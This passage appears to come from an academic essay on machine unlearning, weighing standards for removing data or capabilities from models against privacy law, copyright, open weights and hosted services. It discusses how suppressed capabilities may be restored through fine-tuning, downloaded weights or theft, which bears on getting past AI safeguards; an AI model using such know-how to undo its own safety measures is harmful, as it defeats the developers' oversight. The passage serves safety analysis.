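
When the rotation is lost, a refitted probe recovers s but doesn't reconnect it to the later layers that used it. Fine-tuning might reconnect it quickly, but the probe's success doesn't show that it will. Harding and Sharadin allow evidence from a model's internal states, since many capabilities require a model to keep track of some property of its input. But their definition requires reliable success at the task itself, so a test of programming skill has to run the programs the model writes.

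### Erasure requests, open weights and hosted services

Surviving information matters if someone can use it to do what the removal was meant to prevent.

Privacy law alone serves more than one purpose. Bogen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often assume the EU's right to erasure covers trained models as well as training data, though this is still debated. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, the equivalence standard fits. A model retrained without the data would meet that standard, even if it could still infer things about the person from data that others had agreed to share.

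If a person objects to having their information exposed, retraining the model without it may not be enough. The model can still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like, or guess the person's health from data about similar people. The same problem arises in copyright. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of the character under those licences.

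European case law on search engines is closer to the access standard. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on requests to remove search results about a person. Google had to hide the links in its European versions but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Its measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access from within the EU, so the ruling allows the cost standard as a fallback. Blocking can conflict with the information standard, because a filter that catches someone's personal details may need to store them.

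Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require true removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. The court's ruling complicates the claim about data protection law, and suppression can be enough for harmful knowledge only while the developer controls the system.

The access standard does not protect against misuse of open weights, because nobody can enforce a filter on a downloaded model. The information standard is usually out of reach, since much of what a model needs for a dangerous task also has legitimate uses. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Equivalence is also not enough, because of models like the fast learner. That leaves the cost standard, and a developer who relies on it should state how many examples, how much computing and which ways of asking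 the tests allowed, and what it would take an attacker to get the same knowledge elsewhere.

The access standard is reasonable for a hosted service that accepts only prompts, and both rotations could meet it. The tests have to cover everything the service lets users do, including asking yes-or-no questions and holding long conversations. Hosting also allows safeguards that need the developer's cooperation. For example, Goel and colleagues turn their measure into a risk score that determines when the system declines a question.

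If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer also has to consider what a modest amount of training would restore. A developer who thinks someone might steal the weights should judge a hosted model by the same standard as an open one, which is how hard the capability is to restore.
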